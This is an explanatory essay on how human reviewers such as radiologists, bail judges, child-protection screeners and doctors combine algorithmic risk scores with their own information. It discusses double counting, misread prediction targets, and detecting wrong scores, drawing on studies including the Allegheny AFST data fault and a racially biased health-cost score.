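Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two errors the radiologists made when revising their views. They gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and they treated those predictions as statistically independent of their own information. The August 2026 version of the paper still reports both findings.

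The second error is a form of double counting. Two people who reach the same conclusion have reason to become more confident if they used different evidence, but much less reason if they both read the same X-ray. In an invented example, half of the patients have a condition, and the software has already extracted everything the radiologist can see in the image, so the correct probability is the software's. The table shows the results for a radiologist who treats the two readings as independent, and for one who makes that mistake and also gives the software's evidence half its proper weight (by taking the square root of its odds).

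| Software's estimate | Radiologist's own estimate | Correct answer | Treating them as independent | Also underweighting the software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 84% | 78% |
| 90% | 30% | 90% | 79% | 56% |

Distrust of the software partly offsets the double counting when the two agree, but it adds to the error when they disagree, leaving the radiologist near 50 percent on a case where the right answer is 90 percent. Training radiologists only to trust the software more would therefore improve their estimate in the lower row, but would move it from 78 percent to 84 in the upper row, further from the truth.

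Economists call this error correlation neglect. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) model it formally in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. In their model, a person has private information, receives an AI recommendation, and may combine the two imperfectly. The effect of the assistance depends heavily on the marginal value of the AI's information, meaning what it adds to what the person already knows. An accurate system that has learned from the same sources as the reviewer may therefore help her less than a less accurate one with access to different records.

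*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) tries to establish how much overlap is too much, measuring it by the correlation between the person's errors and the system's. They argue that above a certain threshold, no rule that combines the two answers according to each side's confidence can be more accurate than the better side alone. They give the example of two radiologists who trained at the same institution and rely on the same rules of thumb. The general idea is sound, since two readers who are wrong about the same patients can't catch each other's mistakes. But the threshold is unusable. They describe their formula for it as exact only when accuracy is close to guessing. For two parties who are each right 80 percent of the time, the text gives a threshold of 0.8, while the formula gives 3.2, which is higher than any correlation can be.

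Agarwal and colleagues conclude from the radiology results that, unless someone can correct these errors, it is best to send cases to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and rarely to a radiologist with the AI's help.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports similar results from a later experiment, in which people fact-checked statements with the help of an AI system that gave the probability that each was true. One of the researchers told MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy that when the AI was very confident, the fact-checkers did worse than it would have done alone. They could see the AI's probability, so they would have done at least as well as the AI if they had used it well. The researchers found that this came less from distrust of the AI than from people's overconfidence in their own information. In the best policy they identified, the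 AI decides the cases it is confident about, and people see its prediction and decide the uncertain ones. Showing people the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing up the cases.

If overconfidence is the main problem, accuracy figures for the AI address the wrong belief. The fact-checkers' main mistake was giving their own evidence too much weight, not underrating the system. A reviewer who isn't told which facts the system has already used can easily do the same, because everything she has learned about a case feels like something she is adding.

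Dividing the cases between people and the machine avoids having to combine two estimates. But it isn't possible where the law or the organisation requires a person to make every decision, and it wastes any private information people have about the cases that go to the machine. A confident prediction can be wrong because of one fact that only a person would have come across.

### Bail judges who override

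Judges deciding whether to release a defendant before trial see the person, hear the lawyers and often have an algorithm's recommendation. It is hard to tell whether their overrides help, because the court learns what released defendants do but never what detained defendants would have done if released. Outcomes recorded only for cases that received a certain decision are called selective labels. If a judge detains someone the algorithm would have released, no record can show that the algorithm was right.

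Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, developed methods for measuring the effect of overrides despite this gap. They applied these methods to bail decisions in one US city, using data that begin in October 2016, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. They found that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they made discretionary overrides, and that most of the judges chose their overrides no better than chance. The same figures appear in the journal version.

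The other 10 percent of judges were both more accurate and fairer than the algorithm when they overrode it. Angelova and colleagues found what they call suggestive evidence that these judges were more likely than the rest to use relevant private information and less likely to overreact to highly salient events.

Both traits can be described using the likelihood ratio. Relevant private information is a fact whose ratio is still far from 1 after accounting for the algorithm's inputs. A salient event is a memorable one, such as an alarming detail in the police report. If the algorithm already uses that detail, a judge who reacts to it counts it twice. Otherwise, the detail may deserve some weight, but the judge may still give it a ratio of 10 when it merits 1.5. The two mistakes feel the same to the judge, who would need a list of the algorithm's inputs to know which one to guard against.

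The study does not show that such a list would make the other judges successful. The successful minority may know the algorithm better, or they may be better at telling informative facts from striking ones. To find out, an experiment would have to change only what reviewers know about the inputs.

### Telling people which inputs the system uses

Balakrishnan and colleagues did this in a second experiment on predicting demand. They told participants which features the algorithm used, but not how it turned them into a prediction. Participants' prediction error fell by 25 percent because they got better at judging how to depart from the algorithm's predictions. This supports the idea that people average their own predictions with the algorithm's partly because they can't tell which of their information it hasn't already used.

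In a third experiment, the researchers encouraged participants to depart from the algorithm's prediction only because of their private information, instead of averaging that prediction with their own. Error fell by 34 percent. The two percentages come from separate experiments, so the gap between them is a rough guide to how much this instruction helps beyond a list of inputs.

The instruction is close to Bayes' rule in everyday words. The reviewer starts from the system's estimate, then considers what she knows that the system doesn't and how far that should move the number. She doesn't have to make a complete estimate of her own, which would draw mostly on facts the system has already used. Chen and colleagues describe related work by Ibrahim and colleagues (2021) on predicting how long operations would take. Ibrahim and colleagues recommended giving the algorithm a person's adjustment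 for private information instead of the person's full forecast.

Chen and colleagues analyse an even simpler way of departing only for a reason, in which the person sets a limit and otherwise leaves the recommendation alone. In their example, software recommends a petrol price of $5.10 a gallon. The station manager believes that anything above $5.00 will fail because the station round the corner charges $4.80, so she sets the price at $5.00. If the software had recommended $4.90, she would have accepted it. Someone who averaged would have changed the price both times.

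Chen and colleagues show that if the algorithm keeps getting closer to the best decision as it receives more data, and the manager's limit doesn't improve, then with enough data the limit usually adds nothing. In one of the exceptions, the limit can help because the software doesn't take full account of what competitors are doing. Chen and colleagues mention that real pricing software may lack the prices of nearby rivals unless its owner subscribes to a service that supplies them. So the manager's limit might help at one station but not at another, depending on a subscription she may never have heard of. These results are theoretical, worked out in detail for simple linear models, and Chen and colleagues did not test the limit on managers.

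### An experiment in which disclosure did not help

Three years before the demand experiments were published, Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2023) had tested the same remedy, with a less encouraging result, in *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables*. They recruited 664 people in the United States through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants, and through Facebook groups and the neighbourhood network Nextdoor. Each participant predicted the sale prices of 24 houses using real data from Ames, Iowa.

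For each house, participants saw eight features and a price predicted by a statistical model that used only five of those features. The researchers had withheld the number of full bathrooms, the type of heating and a rating of the house's material and finish from the model, which lowered its accuracy from about 81 to 70 percent. They chose the houses so that the missing features should raise the predicted price for half of them and lower it for the rest, which meant that participants could not succeed by always guessing higher than the model.

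All participants practised on 12 houses, learning the true price after each one, then predicted 12 more without feedback. The groups differed only in what they were told about the missing inputs.

- One group received no notice.
- Another group received a single notice before practice began, which named the three features that the model lacked.
- The remaining group received the same notice, and the screen also highlighted the three features on every house, in practice and in the test.

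Reminders on every house changed how people arrived at their predictions. Holstein and colleagues checked how well they could reconstruct each person's predictions from only the model's price and the three missing features. With these reminders, the part they could not explain this way fell by almost half, and all of that drop came from people who had spent a lot of time browsing houses online. In the other groups, people with that experience had often disregarded the model and made their own estimates from all the features. One of them, who had seen the single notice, dismissed the model's predictions "especially since they were missing information".

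An experienced participant who had the reminders used the notice differently, assuming that the model was "taking an average stance" on the features it lacked. This participant started from the model's price and adjusted it up or down for the actual bathrooms and finish. That method is very nearly correct. A model that lacks the number of bathrooms in effect prices the house as if it had the usual number for houses with the same recorded features. If such houses usually have two bathrooms, finding two is no reason to change the price, but finding a third may be.

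But the reminders did not clearly improve accuracy. In all three groups, people's predictions were closer to the true price than the model's, by $17,841 on average.

| Group | How much closer than the model, on average |
|---|---|
| No notice | $17,466 |
| One notice before practice | $15,560 |
| Notice and reminders on every house | $20,226 |

The group with constant reminders did best, but its lead over the group with no notice was too small, given the spread in the results, to rule out chance. The study by Holstein and colleagues therefore leaves open whether reminders improve accuracy. The estimated improvement was larger among the experienced participants, but there were far fewer of them.

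Among people with less experience of house prices, those who received the single notice made larger errors than those who received no notice. The practice can't explain the difference, because every group had it. Holstein and colleagues suggest that the notice lowered people's trust in the model without guiding them on how to use it, which may have been a case of algorithm aversion. Less experienced people who also had the reminders showed no such harm, perhaps because they could confine their doubts to three named features. The harm was small and only just statistically significant, so it suggests a risk but doesn't establish a general rule. A single notice during induction is an obvious and cheap way for an organisation to disclose a system's inputs, but this experiment gives no support for relying on it.

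### Why the experiments disagree

Practice with feedback is probably part of the answer. People who had no notice could still discover what the model was missing, because they saw the true price 12 times. One wrote that they went higher than the model when the ratings were above 6, and lower otherwise. Across all the groups, people learned to use the bathrooms and the rating, and 80 percent mentioned at least one of the missing features when they described their method. A notice can't add much to what people have already worked out. Call screeners and judges get no comparable feedback, and may wait months or years to learn an outcome, if they ever do.

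The number of features also matters. A reviewer can read through eight in a few seconds, but Holstein and colleagues point out that a child-protection call screener has hundreds available and is much less likely to notice without help which of them the system lacks. They expect reminders to help more in such work, but did not test this.

The experiments also posed different problems. The model lacked the same three features for every house, so participants always had some private information and needed only to judge the size and direction of its effect. Balakrishnan and colleagues were interested in people whose private information is valuable for some predictions and worthless for others. Constant weights do the most damage in that situation, so knowing the model's inputs can help the most. Hotline work is more like this, because some callers repeat what is already on file and others report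 something no database contains.

A notice can also change which people reviewers make errors about, even if the average size of those errors stays the same. Holstein and colleagues warn that reminders could bring out biases when the missing information is an impression instead of a recorded fact. A doctor told to consider a patient's emotional state, because the system can't, may read it well in patients who share the doctor's background and badly in others. Asking reviewers to write such impressions down could make their judgments worse, since people who have to state their criteria sometimes switch to ones that are easier to put into words but less reliable.

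### When a missing fact is already in the score

A reviewer needs to know how much a fact would add to what the system already has, but a list of inputs shows only whether the system has that fact. In the house-price experiment, the type of heating was one of the best predictors of price on its own, and the model did not have it. Adding it still improved the model's accuracy by less than 1 percent, because the model already had features that were correlated with heating and carried most of the same information.

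A participant could therefore know exactly what the model was missing and still double count by changing the price because of the heating. There were signs of this during practice, when less experienced people who had received a notice began to use the heating, apparently because the notice named it. They had stopped by the test, presumably because they had learned from the true prices that it didn't help. Holstein and colleagues did not observe double counting in the test and suggest this may be because the heating hardly varied. Ten of the 12 practice houses had the same type, which made it easier to learn that heating mattered little. A redundant feature that varied more might have misled people for longer.

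The same thing can happen at a hotline. Suppose the system has no record of a family's income but does have its address, its contacts with public services and the number of earlier reports. A reviewer who learns that the family is poor and checks the list of inputs won't find income there. The list is accurate, but it could lead her to adjust for poverty when the score may already largely reflect it.

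A list of inputs can also fail to show how much detail the system has about each one. The AFST's second version used broad categories of allegation, so a screener who saw "allegation" on a list might conclude that there was nothing left to add, even though the caller's description of what happened last night could still matter a great deal. The list would be more useful if each entry stated how much detail the system uses.

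If the fact exists as data, the developers can measure what it adds by training the model with and without it and comparing the results, as Holstein and colleagues did with the heating. But systems often lack a fact because nobody has recorded it. Holstein and colleagues note that this test is then impossible, and that without strong theory or expert knowledge, it is hard to tell whether reminding reviewers of the fact would help them or lead them to count it twice.

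The organisation would have to start recording the fact. Reviewers could tick a box whenever a caller reported current heavy drinking, and the organisation could later compare families with the same records and the same 30 percent estimate. If about 30 percent of those with a tick had lost a child, the score already accounted for the drinking and reviewers should not adjust it. If the figure was nearer 56 percent, they should apply the full ratio of 3. This would take years of outcome data, and reviewers' own decisions would affect which outcomes the organisation could observe. But it would give reviewers a number they can't get from their experience of families in general.

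## Misreading what the score predicts

The hotline reviewer who raised a 30 percent estimate because of a mother's drinking was at least revising a forecast of the event she had in mind, but many reviewers are revising a forecast of something else. Developers can train a system only on outcomes recorded for many past cases, and what a reviewer has to judge often isn't recorded. The developers then choose a recorded outcome for the system to predict, called its target. A reviewer who assumes the target is the outcome she has to judge can make a sound prediction worse, even if the information she adds is correct.

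An organisation has a broad aim, such as safe children or healthier patients. It needs a column of data to stand for that aim, so it picks removal from home or medical spending. The screen then shows a 17 or the words "high risk", but not what the score predicts. The reviewer reads the score as if it were about the decision she has to make.

The news site The Appeal reports that people sometimes use tools that predict whether someone will return to court as if they predicted the risk of another offence. Suppose a score correctly puts a defendant's chance of missing his court date at 40 percent, but the judge thinks the number is his chance of committing a new crime. She sees nothing in his record to justify it, decides that 10 percent is more accurate, and releases him without conditions. She may well be right about the risk of a new crime, but she has dismissed a correct estimate of the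 risk that he will miss court, and a reminder call might have got him there. If she had misread the score in the same way but trusted it, she might have jailed a harmless man because he was at risk of missing a court date.

### Danger today and removal within two years

The hotline staff whom Kawakami and colleagues interviewed judged whether a child was in immediate danger, while the AFST predicted outcomes over the next two years. The developers chose the longer period to complement the staff's focus on the present.

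In an invented case, a school reports a 15-year-old for truancy. The family has a long history with the county's services and the score is 19, so investigation is the default. Suppose 40 of every 100 families with the same records and the same kind of report will have a child removed within two years, but only 2 have a child in danger this week. The screener hears nothing alarming from the caller, and the supervisor agrees to override the default and close the report. Fourteen months later, the mother relapses into drug use and a court orders the child's removal.

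The high score was justified, and the screener correctly judged that the child was safe that day. But in the county's data, the case appears as a high score, a closed report and a removal, which looks like a missed warning. If staff closed all 100 reports, an analyst would count 40 misses by the system's target, which is removal, but only 2 by the staff's standard, which is immediate safety.

The opposite correction, investigating a report despite its low score, can look just as bad. Kawakami and colleagues describe a low-scoring report that staff sent for investigation because of worrying details about a relative whose visit the model could not take into account. If the investigator had confirmed the danger and the relative had left, the child would have stayed at home. The data would then show a low score, an investigation and no removal, so a successful intervention would look needless.

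Closing the truancy report was not necessarily the best decision. Even if the child is safe today, a 40 percent chance of removal may be a good reason to send someone if a visit can lower that chance. The score and the screener's judgement of immediate danger aren't enough to decide whether to send someone. The screener would also need to know what the county wants staff to do about long-term risk.

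One worker objected to the target more fundamentally, pointing out that the office's involvement itself makes removal more likely, because only the office can remove a child. On this view, the AFST partly predicts what the agency will do, and a family that the agency watches closely could score higher than an equally dangerous family that it watches less.

### A health score that predicted spending

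In the AFST, the target and the reviewer's question differ mainly in time. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) measured a different kind of mismatch in a commercial system that US hospitals used to choose patients for an extra-care programme. The programme offered patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The score was meant to find those patients, but its target was each patient's total medical costs in the following year.

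At the hospital Obermeyer and colleagues studied, the system automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme. It referred those above the 55th to their own doctors, who received information from the patients' health records and insurance claims and considered whether to enrol them. The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients with their later costs and health.

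The score predicted costs almost equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs a year than White patients with the same number of conditions, so a system that predicted their costs accurately had to underestimate how sick they were. Possible reasons for the lower costs include poorer access to care and less trust in doctors.

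A list of the system's inputs could make this worse for a careful doctor. A doctor who had learned not to count a fact twice might see diabetes on the list and decide not to adjust the score. But the system used the diagnosis to predict spending, so the diagnosis can still justify a correction if the doctor wants to know how much help the patient needs. Bayes' rule, as the hotline reviewer applied it, works only when the system's odds and the reviewer's fact concern the same outcome.

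Doctors were in a good position to make such corrections because they could see the records. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the patients who actually joined the programme, 1.3 percent of the sample, with groups of the same size chosen by simple rules.

| How patients enter the programme | Black patients in the programme | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% | 3.3% |
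| At random among patients with similar scores | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| Worst predicted health among patients with similar scores | 26.9% | 6.4% |
| Highest predicted cost overall | 17.2% | 4.7% |
| Worst predicted health overall | 29.2% | 7.6% |

The share of Black patients among those actually enrolled was only about a tenth of the way from what random choice would have produced to what choice by health would have produced. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors made up for a small part of the bias, but they report a P value of 0.83 for the difference from random choice, so even that could be chance. More discouragingly, the last column shows that the patients who joined accounted for no more of the hospital's chronic illness than a random draw at the same scores would have.

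Enrolment also depended on factors such as which practice a patient attended and whether the patient lived in a nursing home, so the table doesn't isolate the doctors' judgement. The article doesn't report whether the doctors knew that the score predicted cost. It shows how little correction took place, but not whether telling them would have led to more.

Changing what the score predicted reduced the disparity far more. The manufacturer confirmed the disparity in its own data from about 3.7 million patients, in which Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the company to replace cost with a mixture of predicted health and predicted cost, the excess fell by 84 percent, to 7,758. Predicting cost had made some sense, since the programme was partly meant to save money. But a doctor reviewing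 one patient at a time had no practical way to undo the effect of that choice across the hospital.

### Young defendants in Virginia

A score's target may cover only part of what a decision depends on, even when everyone understands the target. In July 2002 Virginia introduced a statewide risk score for people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences, aiming to keep the lowest-risk quarter out of jail or prison. The score predicted whether a person would be convicted of a new felony within three years of returning to the community. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) studied how judges used it.

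A judge received a cover sheet showing the sentence range from the state's guidelines and, below it, a box labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment", which was ticked if the defendant's score was under the cutoff. To see the score itself, the judge had to look through the worksheets. The score ranked defendants but did not give their probability of reoffending.

A recommendation for diversion influenced sentencing. Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants just below the cutoff with those just above it, who were similar except for the recommendation. Those recommended for diversion were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. Still, judges diverted fewer than half of all defendants who had the recommendation.

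To find the overall effect, Stevenson and Doleac compared sentences before and after the change, using defendants who were not eligible for a score as a comparison group. Incarceration of eligible defendants did not fall. The scheme could only recommend leniency, but judges seem to have treated a missing recommendation as a warning, so longer terms for high scorers cancelled out shorter ones for low scorers. Imprisoning the defendants most likely to reoffend could still have reduced crime, but Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that it did. Their main estimate was a rise of about one percentage point in reconvictions. Over time, judges appeared to use the scores less.

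Age is part of the explanation. Young people reoffend more often, so youth raises the score, but courts have long sentenced young people more leniently because they regard them as less to blame. Stevenson and Doleac estimated how defendants under 23 fared relative to older ones after the score was introduced, and simulated what would have happened if judges had followed every recommendation.

| Change for defendants under 23, relative to older defendants | What happened | With full compliance |
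|---|---|---|
| Probability of jail or prison | Up 4 percentage points | Up 15 percentage points |
| Length of sentence | Up about 12% | Up 53% |

Judges used their discretion to spare young defendants most of the increase in sentence length, which gave up some of the crime reduction the score could have offered, because age is one of its strongest predictors. Prosecutors also contributed, since most convictions came from guilty pleas, many with a negotiated sentence. The forecasts were also weak. Even Stevenson and Doleac's own model explained less than 3 percent of the variation in reoffending. In the journal version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) describe the departures from the score as "suggestive of alternative objectives" and report that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for the young.

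### One departure with three possible causes

Suppose a judge keeps a 20-year-old shoplifter with a high score out of prison. She may not know what the score predicts. If she thinks it predicts violence, she will discount it because nothing in his life suggests violence. She may instead know that it predicts any new felony conviction but think that is the wrong outcome to predict, perhaps because convictions depend partly on where the police look for crime. Or she may accept both the choice of outcome and the prediction, but believe that someone his age deserves another chance.

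A line of training would correct the misinformed judge but wouldn't help the others. Judges who object to the model's target need to discuss it with the people who chose it, and they may need a new model. The belief in a second chance is a view about the purpose of sentencing. *Judging facts, judging norms* makes the underlying distinction between factual predictions about reoffending and the normative judgements about bail and sentencing that courts use them to reach.

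Managers can easily misdiagnose why screeners focus on the immediate allegation. In 2018 a deputy director of Allegheny's human services department attributed this to distrust of the score. Kawakami and colleagues did find distrust, but they also found workers who rejected the idea of screening on a long-term forecast at all, and others who accepted the idea but were unsure how to apply it. More evidence of the model's accuracy would not have addressed either of these problems.

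*Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), a study of criminal court judges and pretrial release, argues that scores can misrepresent risk in ways that undermine the legitimacy of the officials who rely on them. A judge who worries about this has a reason to rely less on a score whose target she doubts, even if she accepts its arithmetic.

### How a single yardstick turns all three into errors

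An analyst testing whether judges improve on an algorithm usually has data on one outcome, such as new convictions. If the judges also care about something else, their choices will look like bad forecasts. Kleinberg and colleagues, who studied bail decisions in 2018, call this the omitted-payoff problem because the analyst has left out a payoff, meaning the value that a decision-maker puts on a result.

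A standard decision rule shows how large the effect can be. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, apply it to judges who must jail or release a defendant. Let c₁ be the cost of jailing someone who would have stayed out of trouble, and c₂ the cost of releasing someone who goes on to offend. The judge should jail the defendant when the probability of an offence is above

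p* = c₁ / (c₁ + c₂)

Suppose an analyst sets c₁ at 2 and c₂ at 3, which puts the threshold at 40 percent. The judge agrees for older defendants, but thinks jail does much more harm to a young person and sets c₁ at 4.5 for anyone under 23, which raises her threshold for them to 60 percent. She and the analyst both know that 100 young defendants each have a 50 percent chance of reoffending.

| Decision on all 100 | Total cost by the analyst's values | Total cost by the judge's values |
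|---|---|---|
| Jail them (50 would have stayed out of trouble) | 50 × 2 = 100 | 50 × 4.5 = 225 |
| Release them (50 reoffend) | 50 × 3 = 150 | 50 × 3 = 150 |

The judge releases all 100 defendants against the score, and 50 new convictions follow. Her decision wastes 50 points by the analyst's values but saves 75 by her own. The records would be the same for a judge who mistook the score for a forecast of violence, or for one who thought convictions were the wrong thing to predict.

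A well-known simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues suggested that an algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24 percent without jailing more people before trial. Stevenson and Doleac argue that such figures may overstate judges' prediction errors, because a reluctance to jail young people would look like poor prediction. This objection is weaker where the law limits judges' aims. In the US city where most bail judges' overrides did worse than the algorithm, judges may consider only the risk that a defendant will fail to appear or commit a new crime. Leniency for its own sake is not a legitimate aim there, so an analyst has better grounds for leaving it out when evaluating judges' decisions.

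Evaluating reviewers on how well they predict the score's target may also reward the wrong change. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2020) reports experiments in which seeing a risk score made people give more weight to risk and less to other considerations. If seeing the score made a judge stop considering a defendant's youth, she would appear to be getting better at her job under this measure.

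### Telling the causes apart

The simplest test is to tell a random half of the reviewers plainly what the score predicts, then compare the two groups' later decisions. Reviewers who had misread the score should change how they depart from the recommendations, while those who reject the target or have other aims should mostly carry on as before. Neither the hospital study nor the Virginia study randomly varied what reviewers knew, so neither can show how much of the problem came from ignorance.

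An analyst can also judge departures by the outcome the reviewers say they care about. At a hotline, that would mean recording whether children in closed reports came to harm in the following weeks, as well as whether they left home within two years. If the staff's departures did badly on removal but well on immediate harm, the staff would be succeeding at a different target. Obermeyer and colleagues' figures allow a rough version of this test for doctors. If the doctors had been selecting effectively for illness, the patients they chose should have been sicker than a random group with similar scores. They weren't, even though the doctors may have had good reasons for objecting to cost as a target.

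Other aims are easiest to see when risk is held constant. Stevenson and Doleac built their own forecast of reoffending from court records and tested whether it predicted judges' departures among defendants with the same official score and recommended sentence. They found no evidence that it did, so the judges don't seem to have been spotting risk that the official score had missed. Judges may still have acted on something they learned in the courtroom, which neither forecast would include. But their leniency towards young defendants fits a practice older than the score, so a misunderstanding of the score is unlikely to explain it. A court could test this further by giving judges written cases that state the same risk of reoffending and differ only in the defendant's age.

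Agreement with a score needs the same scrutiny. Albright, of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases and not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases, which is consistent with judges feeling less exposed to blame. A judge can follow a recommendation to avoid blame without believing the forecast or caring what it predicts.

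Reviewers may depart from a score because they have another aim, but that aim may not be legitimate. Stevenson and Doleac found that, among Virginia defendants in the highest risk category, judges were about three percentage points less likely to divert Black defendants than White defendants with similar scores and recommended sentences. A count of how often judges depart from the score does not distinguish leniency based on youth, which is a recognised ground, from leniency based on race, which is not. The count is even harder to interpret if the organisation has already built its own aims into the recommendation, for instance as a fairness rule or a quota.

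## Not knowing when the recommendation is wrong

A reviewer may know which facts a system used and what it predicts, but still not know whether the recommendation on her screen is wrong. Organisations usually respond to this worry with an accuracy figure. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports an AUC, a common measure of how well a score ranks people, of 0.76 for a Colorado county's tool that, like the AFST, predicts removal from home within two years. If someone picks at random one child whom the county later removed and one whom it did not, the removed child has the higher score about 76 times in 100. That figure helps an organisation choose between systems, but a screener considering a single child needs some sign of whether that child's score is wrong.

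A reviewer needs a stronger sign of error than one might expect to justify an override. Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, 150 of them are wrong, and a wrong yes is as harmful as a wrong no. An override then improves the expected outcome only if the recommendation is more likely to be wrong than right, so the sign has to raise the chance of error from 15% to more than 50%.

| What the reviewer notices | Among the 150 wrong | Among the 850 right | Chance that the recommendation is wrong |
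|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | 15% |
| The family's file is thin | 90 | 170 | 35% |
| The file contradicts a fact the system used | 90 | 40 | 69% |

In this case, 850 recommendations are right for every 150 that are wrong. By the odds rule for combining evidence, a sign justifies an override only if it is more than 850/150, or about 5.7, times as common among wrong recommendations as among right ones. A thin file more than doubles the chance of an error, but a reviewer who overrides every recommendation with a thin file will still do more harm than good, so she should treat it as a reason to look again. If missing a danger is worse than making a needless visit, a weaker sign is enough to justify sending someone.

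Errors are also harder to define when the output is a forecast. In Colorado, the screen estimates that a child with the highest score, 20, has a 48 percent chance of being removed from home. If that estimate is right, more than half of these children will stay at home, so one child staying at home doesn't prove the score wrong. The estimate would be wrong if the true chance were 14 percent, but no single outcome could show that.

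### Three sources of error

A sound model produces a wrong score if it receives incorrect information. The score looks like any other, so a reviewer can discover the problem only by comparing the inputs with the original record. The organisation can look for such errors across all cases at once. If 30 percent of families usually have no earlier reports and the live system suddenly finds none for 60 percent, something has probably gone wrong with the data.

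Even when the facts are correct, the model may handle that type of case badly. In the Colorado trial, most of the model's predictive power came from the family's history with child protection, but 29 percent of the children had no such history. A low score for one of these children may reflect a lack of records more than a safe home. Developers can break down past errors by type of case and give reviewers a list of the types the model handles badly.

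The world may also have changed since the developers trained the model. Developers trained both the AFST and the Colorado tool on reports from 2010 to 2014, and the Colorado trial began in 2020. If a county opens a new service that keeps more families together, children with the same records are removed less often, and every score becomes too high. A screener who sees a few families a day is unlikely to notice. An analyst can compare predicted and actual removals, but has to wait two years to check a two-year forecast. A change in the scores can give an earlier warning. Each score from 1 to 20 originally covered about a twentieth of the children, so if many more of them now score 20, either the families or the records have changed.

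### False zeros in Allegheny County

The AFST had a fault of the first kind. Its live database queries sometimes returned zero for counts and yes-or-no indicators that weren't zero, so the tool could score a family with past agency contact as if it had none. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) reports that the fault persisted until February 2019, two and a half years after launch. Screeners did not know about it, but the databases they consulted still held the correct facts.

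This gave De-Arteaga and colleagues two scores for each report, the one the screener saw and one recalculated later with corrected inputs. The two were usually equal or close. Some differences had a legitimate cause, such as the county learning after the call that a different adult was the alleged perpetrator. The researchers examined decisions up to December 2017, excluding reports that the law required the county to investigate and reports about families already under investigation.

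Screeners investigated correctly and incorrectly scored reports at different rates even when the displayed score was the same, so they were not simply following the score.

| Reports | Share that staff investigated |
|---|---|
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, recalculated score higher | Almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, recalculated score the same or lower | About 30% |
| All reports labelled "mandatory screen-in" | 66% |
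| Reports that carried this label by mistake | 57% |

Staff also investigated about 30 percent of the reports with the lowest displayed scores, but very few of those whose recalculated score was equally low. When a report should have had the mandatory label, they investigated it about as often whatever score they saw, even if the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low. They were less successful when the displayed score was too high. They clearly investigated those reports less often than reports for which the same score was correct only in the highest score group.

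The investigators' findings support the screeners' choices. Among investigated reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county opened a case for services in more than half of those whose score was too low and in 15 percent of the others.

### What the fault cannot show

These results don't show that screeners recognised wrong scores as wrong. A screener who read the file, listened to the caller and gave the score only a little weight would have produced much the same pattern. After the launch, staff investigated 71 percent of reports that qualified for the mandatory label, up from 58 percent of comparable reports before it, so the score did have some influence. But we can't tell from the study whether a screener distrusted a particular score or would have made the same decision without it.

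The recalculated score is also only the model's estimate with better data, so staff who agree with it may still be wrong about the child. The county's decisions to open cases are a more independent check, but they exist only for families that staff chose to investigate, which is another instance of selective labels.

The fault did not affect reports at random. In a 2022 follow-up, De-Arteaga and colleagues could partly predict from other data how far a displayed score would be off. They also compared reports with the same recalculated score, adjusting for the month, the screener and the type of allegation. The odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high when the displayed score was too low as when it was correct. Seeing a lower score can hardly have made screeners more worried, so these reports must have been more serious in ways that neither score captured. After an investigation,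 the odds that the county offered services or reopened a case were about 2.8 times as high for the reports with scores that were too low. Some of the gap in the 2020 results therefore comes from differences between the families.

The follow-up also contains a hint of automation bias. Staff investigated reports with a mistaken mandatory label more often than similar reports without one, and those investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. There were only 41 such reports, too few for a firm conclusion, but the direction makes sense because a screener who wanted to close one of them had to persuade a supervisor. This is compatible with the lower investigation rate for mistaken labels in the table, since staff may have overridden wrong labels more often than right ones and still followed them too often.

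By departing from the score, staff also narrowed a racial gap in investigations. If the county had investigated the same number of reports but chosen those with the highest displayed scores, it would have investigated 66 percent of reports involving a Black child and 51 percent of the rest. Staff investigated 62 percent and 53 percent. They did not follow the score more closely for one group than for the other, so De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the smaller gap to the other facts staff considered.

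### Records, calls and experience

The most plausible reason for the screeners' success is that they never depended on the score for their facts. They heard the call, and they could open the same administrative records that the faulty queries had misread. Many had also screened reports for years without a score and knew how to interpret a family's file. Cheng and Chouldechova report that handling a call and writing it up took 25 to 35 minutes on average, which left some time to read the records. De-Arteaga and colleagues identified these conditions by studying the office and talking to its staff, but did not test them separately.

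The same people would have missed an error in the original record. They could catch the false zeros by checking that record because the zeros arose between the database and the model. If a clerk had entered another man's conviction in a father's file, the screener would have believed it and the model would have used it. A reviewer who sees only a score and a summary generated from the same faulty query would likewise miss the query's errors.

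De-Arteaga and colleagues think that showing screeners the inputs behind each score could have helped or harmed. A screener who saw "earlier reports: 0" beside a file that contained six might have found the fault in its first week, or she might have trusted the list and never opened the file.

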